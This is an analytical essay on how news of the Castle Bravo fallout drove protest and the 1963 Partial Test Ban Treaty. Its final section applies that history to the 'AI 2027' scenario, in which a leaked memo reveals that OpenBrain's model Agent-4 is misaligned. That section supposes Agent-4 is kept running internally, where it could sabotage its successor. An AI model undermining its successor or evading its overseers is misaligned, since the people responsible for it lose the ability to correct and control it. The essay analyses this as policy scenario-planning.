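On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected and about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was outside the official danger zone.

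American officials evacuated the islanders within days, so they knew they had exposed them. The AEC acknowledged the exposure publicly on March 11, after an Ohio newspaper had printed a letter home from a marine who had seen the evacuees, but it claimed that nobody had burns and everyone was well. The boat reached Japan on March 14 with 23 sick crewmen, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later. The boat's radio operator died that September. Although officials could classify the test, they could not keep the crew's burns or the radioactive tuna in Japanese markets secret.

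The news led more than 30 million Japanese to sign petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, to call for a halt to testing. But British ministers were as impressed by the new bomb's power as by its dangers, and in July 1954 the cabinet decided to build one. The ash also contained information useful to weapons designers. Japanese scientists found uranium-237 in it, from which the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that much of the explosion's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium.

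Americans were slower to worry about fallout. Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost badly. By the end of the decade, though, scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Official notes from August 1958 record Eisenhower remarking that world opinion was in some ways more powerful than the new weapons in making America follow certain policies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November.

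The pause in testing lasted until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. That October they set off the largest bomb ever exploded, and the following April Kennedy resumed American tests in the atmosphere. In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

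Historians disagree about how much public opinion contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that protest movements pushed reluctant governments toward it. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats it mainly as part of a Cold War settlement that kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The two explanations are largely compatible, since protest helps explain why governments cared about testing at all, and diplomacy helps explain why they agreed in 1963 rather than five years earlier.

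The Partial Test Ban Treaty did more for public health than for disarmament. It allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The American stockpile had grown from about 2,000 warheads in 1954 to about 28,000 in 1963, while the campaign against fallout was at its strongest.

### Which news leads to restraint

These episodes suggest that news of a rival's strength speeds up racing, while news of harm to a country's own people favors restraint.

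| News | Whose strength it showed | Who was in danger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, as seen from Moscow | A rival's | Soviet cities, from American bombs | Stalin gave the Soviet bomb top priority |
| Johnson's slip, as seen from Washington | America's own, soon after a rival's test | Americans, but the advisers' warning was secret | Truman approved the hydrogen bomb |
| Gaither leaks | A rival's, exaggerated | Americans, from Soviet missiles | More pressure for missiles |
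| Bravo and later fallout | Mostly the testing country's own | Islanders and fishermen, then people everywhere | A pause, then a partial test ban |
| Soviet tests of 1961 | A rival's | People everywhere, from fallout | America resumed testing |

The Gaither Report doesn't fit this pattern well. Its readers learned that a Soviet attack could kill tens of millions of Americans, yet the leak strengthened the case for more weapons. Johnson's slip is also an imperfect fit because he revealed an American project rather than a Soviet one, though people seem to have understood the project as a response to the Soviet bomb.

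A better version of the rule is that news of harm favors restraint mainly when the harm comes from a country's own program and stopping the program would reduce it. Americans could reduce the fallout in their milk by getting their own government to stop testing, but they couldn't stop a Soviet missile that way, and more American missiles seemed to offer some protection. Restraint also depends on what rivals do. In 1961 and 1962, fallout was as harmful as ever, but once the Soviets were testing again, Kennedy was unwilling to be the only one who stopped.

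Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and I have not treated them as independent, since Hiroshima shaped how people understood what came later.

### How a leak about a misaligned AI would be read

The memo about Agent-4 would tell Americans that the danger comes from their own country's project, much as fallout came from their own country's bomb tests. OpenBrain could remove at least some of the danger by switching Agent-4 off. But the memo describes a future harm, as the Gaither group did, and misalignment could not be measured in people's bodies the way fallout was measured in children's teeth. A newspaper story about the memo would also show how powerful Agent-4 is, which would give officials who feared DeepCent a reason to keep it running.

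Chinese leaders would first see a rival's strength. If they believed the evidence, they might also see a danger to China, since a misaligned AI could cross borders as easily as fallout did. The race models include a similar distinction between news of power and news of danger, but the hydrogen bomb debate shows how easily the public can hear only about the power. A company can describe a powerful new model in one sentence that anyone understands, but arguing that it is dangerous may take a long technical memo that the government has reasons to classify.

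A whistleblower therefore has some influence over which news dominates. The noise tests suggest that something may be wrong with Agent-4 but don't reveal how fast it does research. The capabilities that the Times also reports make the story more alarming, but they probably make other countries less likely to show restraint. Leaving out such details would help only a little if the company had already announced that it had AGI, as in *AI 2027*.

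Even a successful campaign might end in something like the test ban, under which governments stopped the tests that people could detect in their food and moved the rest underground. An AI equivalent would restrict public releases while companies went on using stronger models internally, an option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing in November 2026. Underground testing kept most of the fallout away from people, but keeping Agent-4 inside OpenBrain would leave it in a position to sabotage its successor.
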